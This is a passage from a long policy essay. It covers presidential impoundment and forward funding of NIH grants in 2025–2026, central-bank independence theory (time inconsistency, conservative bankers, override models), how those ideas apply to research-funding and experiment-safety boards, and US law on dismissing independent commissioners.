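| NASA | $24.8 billion | about $18.8 billion | $24.4 billion |

Congress also kept NIH's existing institutes, which the president had wanted to merge into eight. Annual appropriations votes therefore protected research quite well, but problems arose before and after them.

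On 21 January 2025, the administration's second day, the health department told its agencies to stop sending notices to the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. By law, NIH must put grant applications through two rounds of peer review and announce the reviewers' meetings in the *Federal Register* beforehand. Without the notices, NIH could not schedule new meetings, so it could award hardly any new grants. The notices did not resume until March. Between February and June, NIH also terminated more than 1,800 existing grants, many because of presidential orders against diversity programmes.

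NIH committed almost $8 billion less in those five months than in the same months of 2024, a fall of 38%, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025). In that decision, dated 5 August, GAO concluded that the administration had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

Impoundment means the executive withholds or delays money the legislature has appropriated. Congress passed the 1974 Act after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programmes he disliked. The Act lets a president withhold money in two ways, both of which require a special message to Congress. A deferral postpones spending within the fiscal year, for a few permitted reasons such as savings from greater efficiency. A rescission cancels the money for good. The president may hold the funds for 45 days while Congress considers a rescission, and must release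 them if Congress does not approve it. The administration had sent no such message about NIH.

Some delays are still lawful. GAO cites a 2017 review of ARPA-E's grants that held up new awards for several months while officials compared them with the new administration's priorities. GAO accepted that delay because the officials meant to spend the money and released nearly all of it, whereas NIH had ended grants outright. The distinction is sensible, but a new administration can still delay a research agency's awards by several months without breaking the Act.

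In July 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts sided with researchers and ruled that NIH's grant terminations were arbitrary and unlawful. The next month, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the terminations stand while the case continued, because it thought claims for grant money probably belonged in a different court. Laboratories with signed grants could therefore still pursue legal claims, but they had no grant money for salaries in the meantime.

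NIH nevertheless committed all its 2025 funds by 30 September, and it did the same in 2026 after an even slower start. A government shutdown lasted from 1 October to mid-November 2025, and Congress did not complete NIH's annual appropriation until 3 February. OMB had still not released the new money at the end of February, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), *NIH funding in limbo as OMB misses 30-day deadline*. OMB had earlier changed its rules so that the portion agencies receive automatically covered only essentials such as salaries. NIH had made about 30% as many new and renewed awards as usual by that point in the year.

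Most of the money then came late. NIH committed about $1.9 billion a month in grants from January to March and $6.6 billion in August, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), whose members receive much of this money. An annual total doesn't show the delay, but a laboratory that must decide in April whether to keep a technician cannot wait until August for a grant.

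At the end of both fiscal years the president also used a pocket rescission, asking Congress to cancel money so late that the funds would expire before the 45 days were over. The first request, in late August 2025, covered $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court declined to make the administration spend it, citing the president's authority over foreign affairs. The second, on 25 September 2026, covered about $810 million of domestic spending, as NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) explains. About $567 million of that was for services to refugees and other non-citizens.

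Research was a small part of the 2026 request. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* mentions $500,000 for a University of California study of health care for transgender patients. Four days after the announcement, GAO told Congress that the manoeuvre was illegal "regardless of size", according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on whether a president may time a request this way.

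A pocket rescission works only if the funds expire before the 45-day withholding period ends, so here, at least, the choice of appropriation would make a clear difference. Annual money is vulnerable every September, and two-year money only in its second September. No-year money is not vulnerable because it remains available after the 45 days.

In another decision on research, *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality* (7 October 2026), GAO found that the administration had unlawfully withheld $78 million from the agency in fiscal year 2025, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. That fiscal year had ended twelve months before the ruling. The agency funds research on patient safety and the delivery of care. The director of advocacy at AcademyHealth, a group for health researchers, said that the agency had issued no new research grants for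 18 months and that the staff who ran its grants had all gone.

GAO's decisions do not bind the executive. Its head may sue to have money released, but GAO has done so only once, in 1975. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, says that this body of law is often exempt from judicial review. Congress can make its instructions more specific or hold up the administration's nominees. Otherwise the Act relies on presidents' reluctance to break the law openly, and public exposure has not stopped the current president from doing so.

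Some members of Congress have tried to limit executive control over appropriated funds. Representative Brendan Boyle proposed requiring OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire. In the autumn of 2026, senators of both parties were drafting language to keep the White House out of NIH's grant decisions, according to Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026). In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee told agencies to submit monthly reports listing every continuing grant whose next instalment was more than 14 days late. Explanatory statements carry political weight but usually lack the force of law.

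By then, the president had asked for a further cut to NIH in 2027, which Rock-Torcivia (2026), *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*, puts at $5.2 billion. In June, the House committee voted for a 0.2% increase instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five bills on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to fund.

### Five years of grants from one year's budget

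NIH committed its whole budget by September 2025 partly because it changed how it paid for grants. In June it announced that half of its remaining money for new grants that year must go to awards paid in full at the start, a practice called forward funding. Roll Call's *Budget maneuvers expected to reduce NIH funding opportunities* gives the example of a five-year, $5 million grant, which NIH would usually have funded at $1 million a year but would now fund in full on the first day.

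When an agency pays for a five-year grant in full at the start, the researcher no longer depends on four future votes in Congress. But the budget did not grow to match, so fewer new grants can start. A hypothetical agency with $100 million a year could run 100 five-year grants at $1 million a year each. Every year 20 would end, the other 80 would need $80 million, and the remaining $20 million would start 20 new ones. If the agency began paying for every new grant in full, at $5 million each, the same $20 million would start only four.

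| Year | Owed on old grants ($m) | Left for new grants ($m) | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The number of new awards recovers by the fifth year, as the old instalments run out, but the number of active grants does not return to 100 until the ninth. Over the transition, the agency makes 40 fewer awards, worth $200 million, and ends up holding that money for the later years of grants it has already signed. Senator Tammy Baldwin's complaint in June 2025 that the policy would put billions "in escrow" is a fair description.

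A milder rule, under which the hypothetical agency spends only half of its $20 million on grants paid in full up front, does less damage. The agency can start two of those and ten ordinary grants, so new awards fall from 20 to 12, or by 40%. NIH at first expected a very similar percentage drop, from 10,086 new competing grants in 2024 to 6,095 in 2025.

The actual fall was about half as large. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) counts 8,161 competing awards (new grants and renewals that go through a fresh competition) for research projects in 2025, down 20.5% from 10,265 in 2024. Spending on research projects rose by 3%. The share of applications that succeeded dropped from 18.5% to 13.0%. Forward funding explains only part of this drop, because scientists also submitted 13% more applications. Even with as many awards as in 2024, the success rate would have fallen to 16.4%.

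Campaigners' figures mostly match NIH's when they measure the same thing. *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026), from ACT for NIH, a group that lobbies for the agency's budget, puts the fall in new competing grants at over 21.8%. NIH's table gives 21.8% for R01s, its standard research grants, and their equivalents, and 20.5% for all research projects. A report covered in Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment* gives a success rate of 17%, well above NIH's 13.0%, but it may count other kinds of grant.

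The amount of money is less certain. Baldwin told a hearing in May 2026 that NIH had put $2.5 billion more into up-front grants in 2025 than in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. The AAMC estimates an increase of less than half that, from $964 million to $2.1 billion, but it counted only competing research projects.

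Congress limited forward funding a few months after Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in the summer of 2025 that Congress could not stop it. Her committee first proposed to bar NIH from raising the share of forward-funded grants above its 2024 level unless the agency made as many awards as it had that year. The final law, in section 240 of the 2026 health appropriations, is looser. It lets NIH keep the 2025 increase in multi-year awards but bars the agency from committing more to them than it did that year.

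NIH seems to have kept within the cap. The AAMC estimates that it spent $1.9 billion on research projects funded up front in 2026, and that these made up 22% of competing project awards, compared with 25% in 2025 and 10% in 2024. The total number of competing awards recovered to within 2% of its 2024 level. This resembles the invented agency's second year, when some old instalments have ended and left more money for new grants, but other things probably helped. More than half of the projects funded up front were small two-year awards, which require much less money at the start than a five-year grant, and NIH no longer owed instalments on the grants it had terminated.

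The cap covers one year. For 2027, the president asked NIH to pay for all new awards up front. That would bring NIH much closer to the invented agency's first year, when new awards fell from 20 to four.

Forward funding does insulate scientists who have won grants. Suppose a new government halves the hypothetical agency's budget to $50 million after the agency has finished its transition. The 80 grants from earlier years are already fully funded, and the agency can start ten more. Under the old method, it would owe $80 million on running grants, so it would have to stop 30 projects partway through and could start no new ones.

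That same protection makes the cut easier to pass. When a smaller budget would disrupt experiments in every congressional district, members hear about it from their universities. If running grants already have all their money, the cut falls on new applicants, who may never learn that they would otherwise have been funded. The White House justified the policy by saying it would "increase NIH budget flexibility", since later budgets would not have to fund continuing projects. Even a signed, fully funded grant is not completely safe, because the 1,800 terminations of 2025 affected researchers who already had awards.

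### The case for voting every year

Legislators have good reasons to resist long commitments. The first is that public money belongs to the voters, and a legislature that commits ten years of it leaves its successors less to decide. In 2016, Congress fixed the Cures Act's brain research funding for 2024 and 2025, though it could not know what the field would need by then.

Research plans should also be open to reconsideration. In 1987 few members of Congress could have known that the Super Collider's cost would more than double, but by 1993 they all knew. One can think the House was wrong to cancel the project and still want someone to have been able to question whether it should continue. A new disease or a failed line of research can justify moving money in any year, which is hard to do when most of the budget was committed in earlier years.

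Annual bills also gave Congress leverage in 2026. Congress used NIH's yearly appropriation to cap forward funding within eight months of that policy's announcement, and to continue a ban on cutting the overhead NIH pays universities. If NIH had been funded by a ten-year mandatory fund, its supporters in Congress would have needed a separate law to do either, and the president could have vetoed that law without shutting down any part of the government.

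Congress can review a programme every year without putting all of its money at risk every year. Most of what it learned about the Super Collider came from cost reports and hearings, which it could also have had under a five-year appropriation. Uncertainty about funding also does harm even when Congress votes to continue it. A biologist who loses a colony of mice or a trained technician during a three-month gap cannot recover either when the money arrives late, and the study of delayed NIH grants that took up Vannevar Bush's argument found lasting harm of this kind to the scientific workforce.

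Spending totals are weak evidence for either side. Baccini and Urpelainen found that American energy research spending was unusually stable for decades under annual votes, and NIH's total barely changed in 2025 and 2026 even though its grants arrived months late. Congress could keep its annual vote on the size of the budget and still give NIH two or three years to commit each year's money. That would end the September rush and make a pocket rescission impossible in the first year, but it would not stop a president who was willing to withhold the money for the full period.

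## Independent boards and the central bank argument

Under multi-year funding, politicians still make the decisions, but less often. A legislature can go further and give the decisions to a board whose members never stand for election. Central banks are the usual model. In most rich countries, a committee of appointed officials sets interest rates, even though a cut just before an election would please many borrowers. Economists have explained in detail why this arrangement might serve the public, so we can check how much of their reasoning applies to research, or to a judgement that an experiment is too dangerous to continue.

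### Why a well-meaning government breaks its promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the argument its modern form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They argued that even a government that understands the economy, shares the public's goals and looks far ahead can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule, because people anticipate its choices. One of their examples is a flood plain where the country would prefer nobody to build. The government could discourage building by promising never to pay for flood defences, if people believed the promise. But they foresee that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost. So they build, and the government pays for the defences.

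This problem is called time inconsistency. The policy that is best to promise in advance is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott say that it is "not due to myopia", so it differs from the short-sightedness of the ministry that skipped a year of safety tests before an election. That ministry discounted harm that would come after the vote, whereas the government with the flood plain takes everything into account. A promise about safety can fail in either way. A laboratory that expects ministers to approve its machine once they have paid for it has little reason to spend money on a safer design at the start, even if those ministers will never face another election.

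Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, set out the problem for inflation. In a simplified version of their model, the country's loss in a given year is

L = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and loans, and λ is the gain from each point of unexpected inflation. Unexpected inflation can reduce unemployment for a while, and it shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that an unexpected 1% rise in prices in 1981 would have saved the US government about $10 billion in this way. The squared term means that each extra point of inflation does more harm than the last.

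By the time the government acts, πᵉ is already fixed. A little more inflation adds π to the loss and takes away λ, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal:

dL/dπ = π − λ = 0, so π = λ.

If λ is 2, the government chooses 2% inflation. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect 2%, and the country gains nothing from the inflation because it surprises nobody. The loss is ½ × 2² − 2 × (2 − 2) = 2. If the government could not inflate, and people knew it, the loss would be zero.

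A promise of zero inflation does not solve the problem, because if people believed it, the government could do better by breaking it. Choosing 2% inflation would reduce the loss to 2 − 4 = −2.

Reputation helps to some extent. In one version of Barro and Gordon's model, a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period. With λ at 2, it gains 2 from cheating and then loses 2 in the next period. Any government that cares less about the next period than about this one will cheat, so it cannot credibly promise zero inflation. It can credibly promise a slightly higher rate, because cheating then gains it less. The lowest rate it can credibly promise is λ(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the weight it gives the next period. Elections do not cause time inconsistency, but they make it worse because a government that may lose office gives the next period less weight. The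 lowest rate is about 0.1% when *q* is 0.9, and about 0.7% for a government that has an even chance of losing office and so gives the next period half weight.

### Conservative bankers, contracts and costly overrides

A law that fixed inflation at zero would remove the temptation, but it would also stop the central bank from responding to a recession. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) reviews several attempts to avoid this trade-off. A small extension of the example shows how they compare. Suppose λ is 1.5 in nine years out of ten and 6.5 in the tenth, when a slump makes extra spending much more valuable. The average is still 2. People form their expectations before they know what kind of year it will be, and the central bank acts afterwards.

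Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. This banker inflates less every year but does too little in a slump. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. In the example, the best banker dislikes inflation about 2.8 times as much as the public does.

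*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995) proposed tying the banker's reward to inflation. If the banker shares society's goals but also pays a fine of 2 for each point of inflation and earns a bonus of 2 for each point below zero, the fine cancels the average temptation to inflate, and the banker can still respond to an unusual year. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson 1995) showed that the government can get the same result by giving the bank a target lower than the inflation rate the government wants.

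Susanne Lohmann's solution, published in 1992, keeps the conservative banker but lets the government override the banker if it accepts a loss. Suppose that the banker always wants zero inflation and that an override would bring the government a loss of 5 from delay and embarrassment. Overriding would gain it about 1.1 in an ordinary year, too little to justify the loss, and about 21 in a slump. The banker knows this and raises inflation to 3.3% in a slump, just enough that an override would gain the government no more than 5, so the government never has to use its power.

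| Who decides | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a slump | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, year by year | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.9 |
| Nobody, because the law fixes inflation at zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rogoff's conservative banker | 0.5% | 2.3% | −0.4 |
| A zero-inflation banker with Lohmann's override | 0% | 3.3% | −0.9 |
| A banker under Walsh's contract | −0.5% | 4.5% | −1.1 |

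The override does well here because its cost is about right. If the cost were 1, the government would threaten the banker even in ordinary years, and if it were 25, the government would not step in even in a slump. Mihov and Sibert think it implausible that a government could choose both the cost and the banker's preferences so precisely. They also point out that nobody can define an emergency precisely enough to stop an opportunistic government from declaring one.

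Lohmann's model also assumes that the government wants what the country wants, so it accepts the penalty for an override only when it has a good reason. A government in a close election might be equally willing to accept that penalty in an ordinary year. A fixed penalty deters overrides that would gain the government little, but it does so equally whether the government is responding to a slump or to a bad opinion poll.

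British law contains something like Lohmann's override. The Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used the power. Ministers can also give ARIA directions on national security grounds, but neither time limit applies to those.

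### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Central banks usually have instrument independence, which is control over interest rates and other tools, but not goal independence, which is control over the objective. Bailey (2026), the Bank of England's governor, explains in *Central bank independence* that few central banks set their own objectives, all run their own operations, and practice varies on who sets the numerical target. The British government sets the Bank's inflation target, now 2%. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

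Leaving the goal to elected politicians makes delegation easier to defend, but it also lets them bypass the board by changing the goal. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law allowed the government to dismiss the governor for missing the inflation target, which had a ceiling of 2%. Inflation exceeded the ceiling in 1995 and 1996. The governor kept his job, and after the 1996 election the new coalition agreed a ceiling of 3% with him. The agreement was published, though, so voters could see the change.

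A safety board could work under the same division. A legislature might set the highest acceptable chance of a serious accident at one in a million a year and ask the board to judge whether an experiment meets that limit. But a minister who could not overrule the board might still be able to change the limit to one in a thousand, and an honest board would then have to approve an experiment it had rejected a month earlier.

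### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), who compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent ones and averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no visible connection with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside. This was a better result than Rogoff's theory predicted, since his conservative banker allows bigger swings in employment.

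A comparison of sixteen countries cannot establish causation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that financial sectors strongly opposed to inflation secured both low inflation and an independent central bank. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governments replaced their central bank governors predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

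Later work mostly supports an effect, but a smaller and less uniform one. Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found clear signs that researchers and journals had favoured significant results, but an effect remained after they allowed for this. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that central bank reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate limits on their politicians' power. Rulers who faced weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits had less of a problem to fix. If safety boards follow the same pattern, they will do little in countries with weak limits on politicians, which need them most.

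Recent studies look directly at political pressure on central banks, regardless of their legal independence. Carola Binder examined reports on 118 central banks and found that, on average, about 10% of them were under political pressure, which was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Thomas Drechsel (2024) used records of meetings between American presidents and Fed officials, and identified pressure from Richard Nixon's efforts to get lower interest rates before the 1972 election. He estimated that milder pressure of the same kind raises prices by several per cent over the following years without raising output. This is what Barro and Gordon's model predicts, although the estimate relies heavily on evidence from one president. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower rates, and annual inflation passed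 85% in October 2022.

Central bankers see a current threat to their independence. In January 2026, Bailey and other central bank heads publicly backed the Fed against threats to its independence, according to RTÉ's *Populism threatens work of international agencies*. That same year, the US Supreme Court ruled on the dismissal of such officials. Pressure can also build without any threat. Schnabel, in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, warns that very large government debts create a tension between price stability and the state's ability to pay. A central bank in that position may hesitate to raise rates even if no politician asks it to hold off.

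### Does delegation only move the problem?

Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that a contract for central bankers only moves the problem of time inconsistency, because somebody has to enforce the contract. In the example, a banker who let inflation reach 6.5% would owe a fine of 13, but a government that had just won an election on the resulting boom would not want to collect it. New Zealand had a sanction and did not use it. Mihov and Sibert, who report McCallum's objection and largely accept it, add that real contracts of Walsh's kind are hard to find.

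One answer is that some promises take governments longer to break than others. A finance minister who controls interest rates can cut them in an afternoon, but one who must first amend the central bank's statute gives workers and lenders months of warning. They will build higher inflation into wages and loans before the cut arrives, so the government loses the gain that depended on surprising them.

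Mihov and Sibert propose a committee that needs no enforcer. In their model, two members serve overlapping terms. "Hawks" always vote for zero inflation, "doves" would like some, and the public cannot tell which is which. A new dove has a reason to vote like a hawk in quiet times, because a hawkish reputation will keep expected inflation low later in the term. In a severe slump, the dove gains more from inflation now than from that reputation, and so votes for inflation. Under a wide range of assumptions, this committee does better than either a zero-inflation rule or a single dove. The government only has to set up the committee and leave it alone. They suggest that opportunistic governments may sometimes manage this, because a lasting constitutional arrangement is easier to commit to than good behaviour year after year.

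Delaying a ministerial override would protect a safety board less than it protects a central bank. Surprise inflation doesn't work if people have advance notice, but ministers would get the same jobs and prestige from publicly demonstrating a new machine even if everyone had known about the override for six months, unless the delay pushed the demonstration past polling day.

### Four premises for copying the central bank

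In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Alan Blinder, who had recently been vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that the case for the Fed's independence applied just as well to many other policies. He sketched an independent tax authority but stopped short of recommending it. Congress would set the broad goals, such as how far to redistribute income, and the authority would design the details. Congress might then accept or reject the whole package in a single vote.

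Blinder asks three questions to decide whether a policy should be handed to experts: whether it depends more on technical skill than on values, whether it needs a long view, and whether it affects people generally or creates obvious winners and losers. He sees "a genuine dilemma" in the third. Interest groups do the most damage where a policy has clear winners and losers, which favours independent experts, but choosing who should lose is a job for elected politicians.

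Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini formalised similar considerations by comparing politicians, who want votes, with officials, who want a reputation for competence. In work published between 2004 and 2008, they favoured officials for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, and where short-termism or powerful vested interests would distort a politician's choice. They favoured politicians where society's preferences are uncertain or likely to change, and where those who lose from a policy need compensation from another part of the budget.

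Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would let an independent agency run a policy only if the legislature can specify the goal, public preferences about it are reasonably stable, and governments have trouble keeping their promises in that field. The agency's tools must also be known to work, and it must not make large choices about who gains and who loses. He wants a community of outside experts who can check the agency's work, a legislature capable of overseeing it, and the law to set out in advance what happens in an emergency.

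These proposals differ in detail, but the case for copying the central bank comes down to four premises.

1. Politicians err in a known direction.
2. People agree on the goal and can measure whether the board is meeting it.
3. Experts can judge better than politicians how to meet it.
4. Somebody can notice the board's mistakes and correct them in time.

Monetary policy satisfies all of these conditions fairly well. Politicians usually want interest rates too low, inflation figures come out every month, and a central bank that has raised rates too far can cut them at its next meeting.

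### Research budgets and research projects

The direction of political bias in research funding is uncertain. Theory suggests that governments nearing an election will neglect basic research, but Castro and Martins could not confirm this with their data. Politicians also fund some projects for too long because of the jobs they bring. A government can correct for inflation bias by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation. Appointing someone who likes research to run a funding board would correct for neglect, but it would also worsen the tendency to prolong projects.

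Setting the board's goal is harder still. A legislature could tell a board to keep public research spending at 1% of national income, and anyone could check whether it had done so, but a country could meet that target with worthless projects. There is also no agreed way to compare the value of a laboratory with that of a hospital. Blinder mentions the choice between cancer and AIDS research as one that needs complex technical judgement, but it also depends on a judgement about whose illness matters more.

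Experts are much better placed to compare two proposals in the same field. Blinder observes that Congress does not usually decide which approaches to cancer research are most promising, and that public agencies already leave many such judgements to specialists. The comparison with central banks is still imperfect, because an interest rate decision does not award money to the central banker who makes it, whereas scientists on a funding board may work for the institutions it pays. California's stem cell institute drew criticism for this conflict of interest. Mistakes in research funding also take longer to show. Most of the effect of a central bank's decisions appears within two or three years, but it might take twenty to learn what a neglected field could have produced.

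There is therefore a reasonable case for letting an independent board choose projects within a budget, but a weak case for letting it set the budget. Ministers must raise taxes and cut other spending to fund that budget, which is the kind of trade-off that Alesina and Tabellini leave to politicians.

### Judging whether an experiment is safe

A safety judgement fits the premises better in some ways. When ministers have promised a demonstration before an election, their likely mistake is predictable, which is to go ahead when they shouldn't. But an accident elsewhere can reverse the pressure. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest nuclear reactors to shut for three months, less than two weeks before an important state election. Whether or not the shutdown was right, electoral pressure then favoured stopping. A board chosen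 only for its caution would counter the usual pressure to go ahead, but it would add to the pressure to stop in cases like this.

Politicians can set the acceptable level of risk, as in the one-in-a-million example, but they can hardly tell whether the board is keeping to it. Suppose one board allows a 1% chance of disaster every year and another allows 0.1%. The careless board has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careful one has a 99% chance. After ten quiet years, a legislature would have almost no evidence about which kind of board it had appointed. It could detect a similar difference between two central banks from inflation figures within a few years.

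The legislature would have to rely on indirect signs, such as near misses, test results and the opinions of outside specialists, which makes Tucker's demand for experts outside the agency especially important. With a new technology, most of the people who understand a machine may work for the project building it, and outside experts may lack the access to check it.

Expert control does not by itself remove the pressure to proceed, either. Blinder's other example of a decision Congress leaves to specialists is when to fly the space shuttle. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing seven people. Congress had not interfered with the launch decision, but NASA had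 a schedule to keep and was responsible for both flying the shuttle and deciding whether it was safe.

The last premise, that someone can correct mistakes in time, holds if the board wrongly halts an experiment but not if it wrongly clears one. A mistaken halt loses the country months and perhaps some staff, and the board can reverse itself when better evidence arrives. Wrongly clearing an experiment may cause harm that no one can undo. A central bank has no such imbalance, since it can usually reverse a bad rise in interest rates as easily as a bad cut. Politicians should therefore be able to stop fairly easily any work that a safety board has cleared, but restarting work that it has halted should require a slow and public procedure.

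### Financial stability, where success is invisible

Most central banks try to prevent banking crises as well as control inflation. Preventing crises resembles safety regulation, and in an April 2026 speech Bailey explains why central banks are less independent in that role. The basic argument for independence is the same as for inflation, because governments want a stable financial system but are tempted to relax the rules to get more lending and growth. But Bailey says that financial stability is "impossible to capture in a single numerical target" and that success "comes when nothing happens", and nobody can say exactly where acceptable risk ends.

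Any single bank rule is hard to defend because a bank that must hold more capital can see what the rule costs it, while the crisis that the rule prevented never appears in any accounts. Each of the regulator's tools may look unnecessary on its own, even though the regulator needs the whole set. Affected firms lobby harder on bank rules than on interest rates, and hardest when the regulator orders a particular firm to do something it would not have chosen. New rules may also need new legislation, which involves ministers and parliaments in the details.

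Lobbying grows as memories of the last crisis fade, even though banks should build up their defences in quiet times. Bailey has often quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people come to believe a new era has arrived. After one such speech, someone politely suggested that he stop quoting Minsky.

As a remedy, Bailey proposes putting both of the central bank's jobs under one objective, the value of money. Controlling inflation protects what a pound will buy, and regulating banks protects the assurance that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. He leaves open whether this objective covers everything a financial regulator should do, and he concedes that independence over financial stability is currently "not robust enough".

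An experiment with a new technology has no obvious equivalent. A legislature could require a fixed set of tests, and the public could check whether the project had passed them. But the developers would then design for the tests, which would miss any danger nobody had thought of. The board would still have to use judgement, and defend it against people who could point to the losses from every delay. The British arrangement also shows that governments will delegate a task like this one without a single number to judge it by. If the comparison holds, support for a safety board should be strongest just after an accident, and the board's most dangerous years should come a decade later.

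### Who elected the board?

Blinder presented his proposal as a cure for public disgust with politics. The political scientists Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 1999 that monetary policy is not special, since short-term thinking and pressure from narrow interests affect nearly everything a government does. If those faults justify taking control of interest rates away from elected politicians, they argued, they also justify taking away control of pensions, taxes and foreign policy. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable should also reconsider the independence of central banks. Voters also cannot remove the experts, who, as Blinder admits, have political views and interests of their own.

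The objection is strongest where a board decides what a society should value, because a board that does this by itself is governing. For example, engineering knowledge is not enough to decide whether a cure for a disease is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills people who never agreed to the risk.

Blinder replies that delegation can be democratic if it meets certain conditions. Congress gave the Fed its independence by an ordinary vote and can take it back. Elected politicians set the Fed's goals and appoint its governors, and they can remove a governor for good cause or overturn a decision by passing a law. In return, the Fed owes the public an honest explanation of what it does. Blinder compares Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens.

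Bailey (2026), in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, gives a similar answer to critics who think central banks are too close to finance or too far from ordinary citizens. He says the Bank of England's authority comes from Parliament, which defines its objectives and can change them. He describes independence as "insulation from short-term political pressures within a democratic framework". He also worries that populist movements claiming to be the only true voice of the people will treat any body that restrains them as an enemy, however accountable that body is by law.

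The Ulysses comparison makes delegation look slightly better than it is. Ulysses bound himself, whereas the Congress that created the Fed in 1913 bound people who were not yet born. This is acceptable because later legislatures can undo the delegation, but that power also brings back McCallum's problem, since they can use it for bad reasons as well as good ones. Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel (2016) write of the Fed's "existential dependence on political support", and a new safety board would not have the Fed's century of history to draw on.

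The democratic case for a safety board is nevertheless stronger than Berman and McNamara's argument implies, provided that the board's task is narrow. A legislature can decide in public how much risk it will accept and leave the board to judge whether a particular experiment exceeds that limit. Ministers who disagree can ask for a higher limit or a vote to override the board's decision. Either way, they would have to tell voters before the experiment that they wanted to accept more danger than the law allowed. Voters would otherwise learn this only after an accident.

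## Legal protection of board members from dismissal

A five-member safety board might vote three to two to halt a government experiment. A president who can dismiss members at will could restart the work without publicly overriding the board, by replacing one of the three with someone who favours continuing. If the members expect this, one of the three may vote to continue in the first place, and the president then gets the same result without a dismissal that voters could notice.

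The usual defence is for-cause protection, which allows a government to dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct, and not for disagreeing with it. It works together with long, staggered terms, since without it a government could dismiss officials before their terms ended. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A president who cannot dismiss governors fills two seats in a four-year term, two short of a majority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, so about three terms end in four years. Resignations speed up turnover on both boards. The protection therefore delays a president's control of a board, and the legislature determines the length of the delay when it sets the terms.

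### From a Portland postmaster to the FTC

The US Constitution describes how the president appoints senior officials but mentions their removal only by impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, although a statute required that consent.

Nine years later the Court limited that ruling. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who disliked his programme, two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC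 exercised no executive power, because it helped Congress by investigating and helped the courts by recommending remedies.

Congress later created dozens of commissions on the FTC's model. A few, such as the Federal Election Commission, had no written protection against dismissal, but presidents generally treated their members as protected.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

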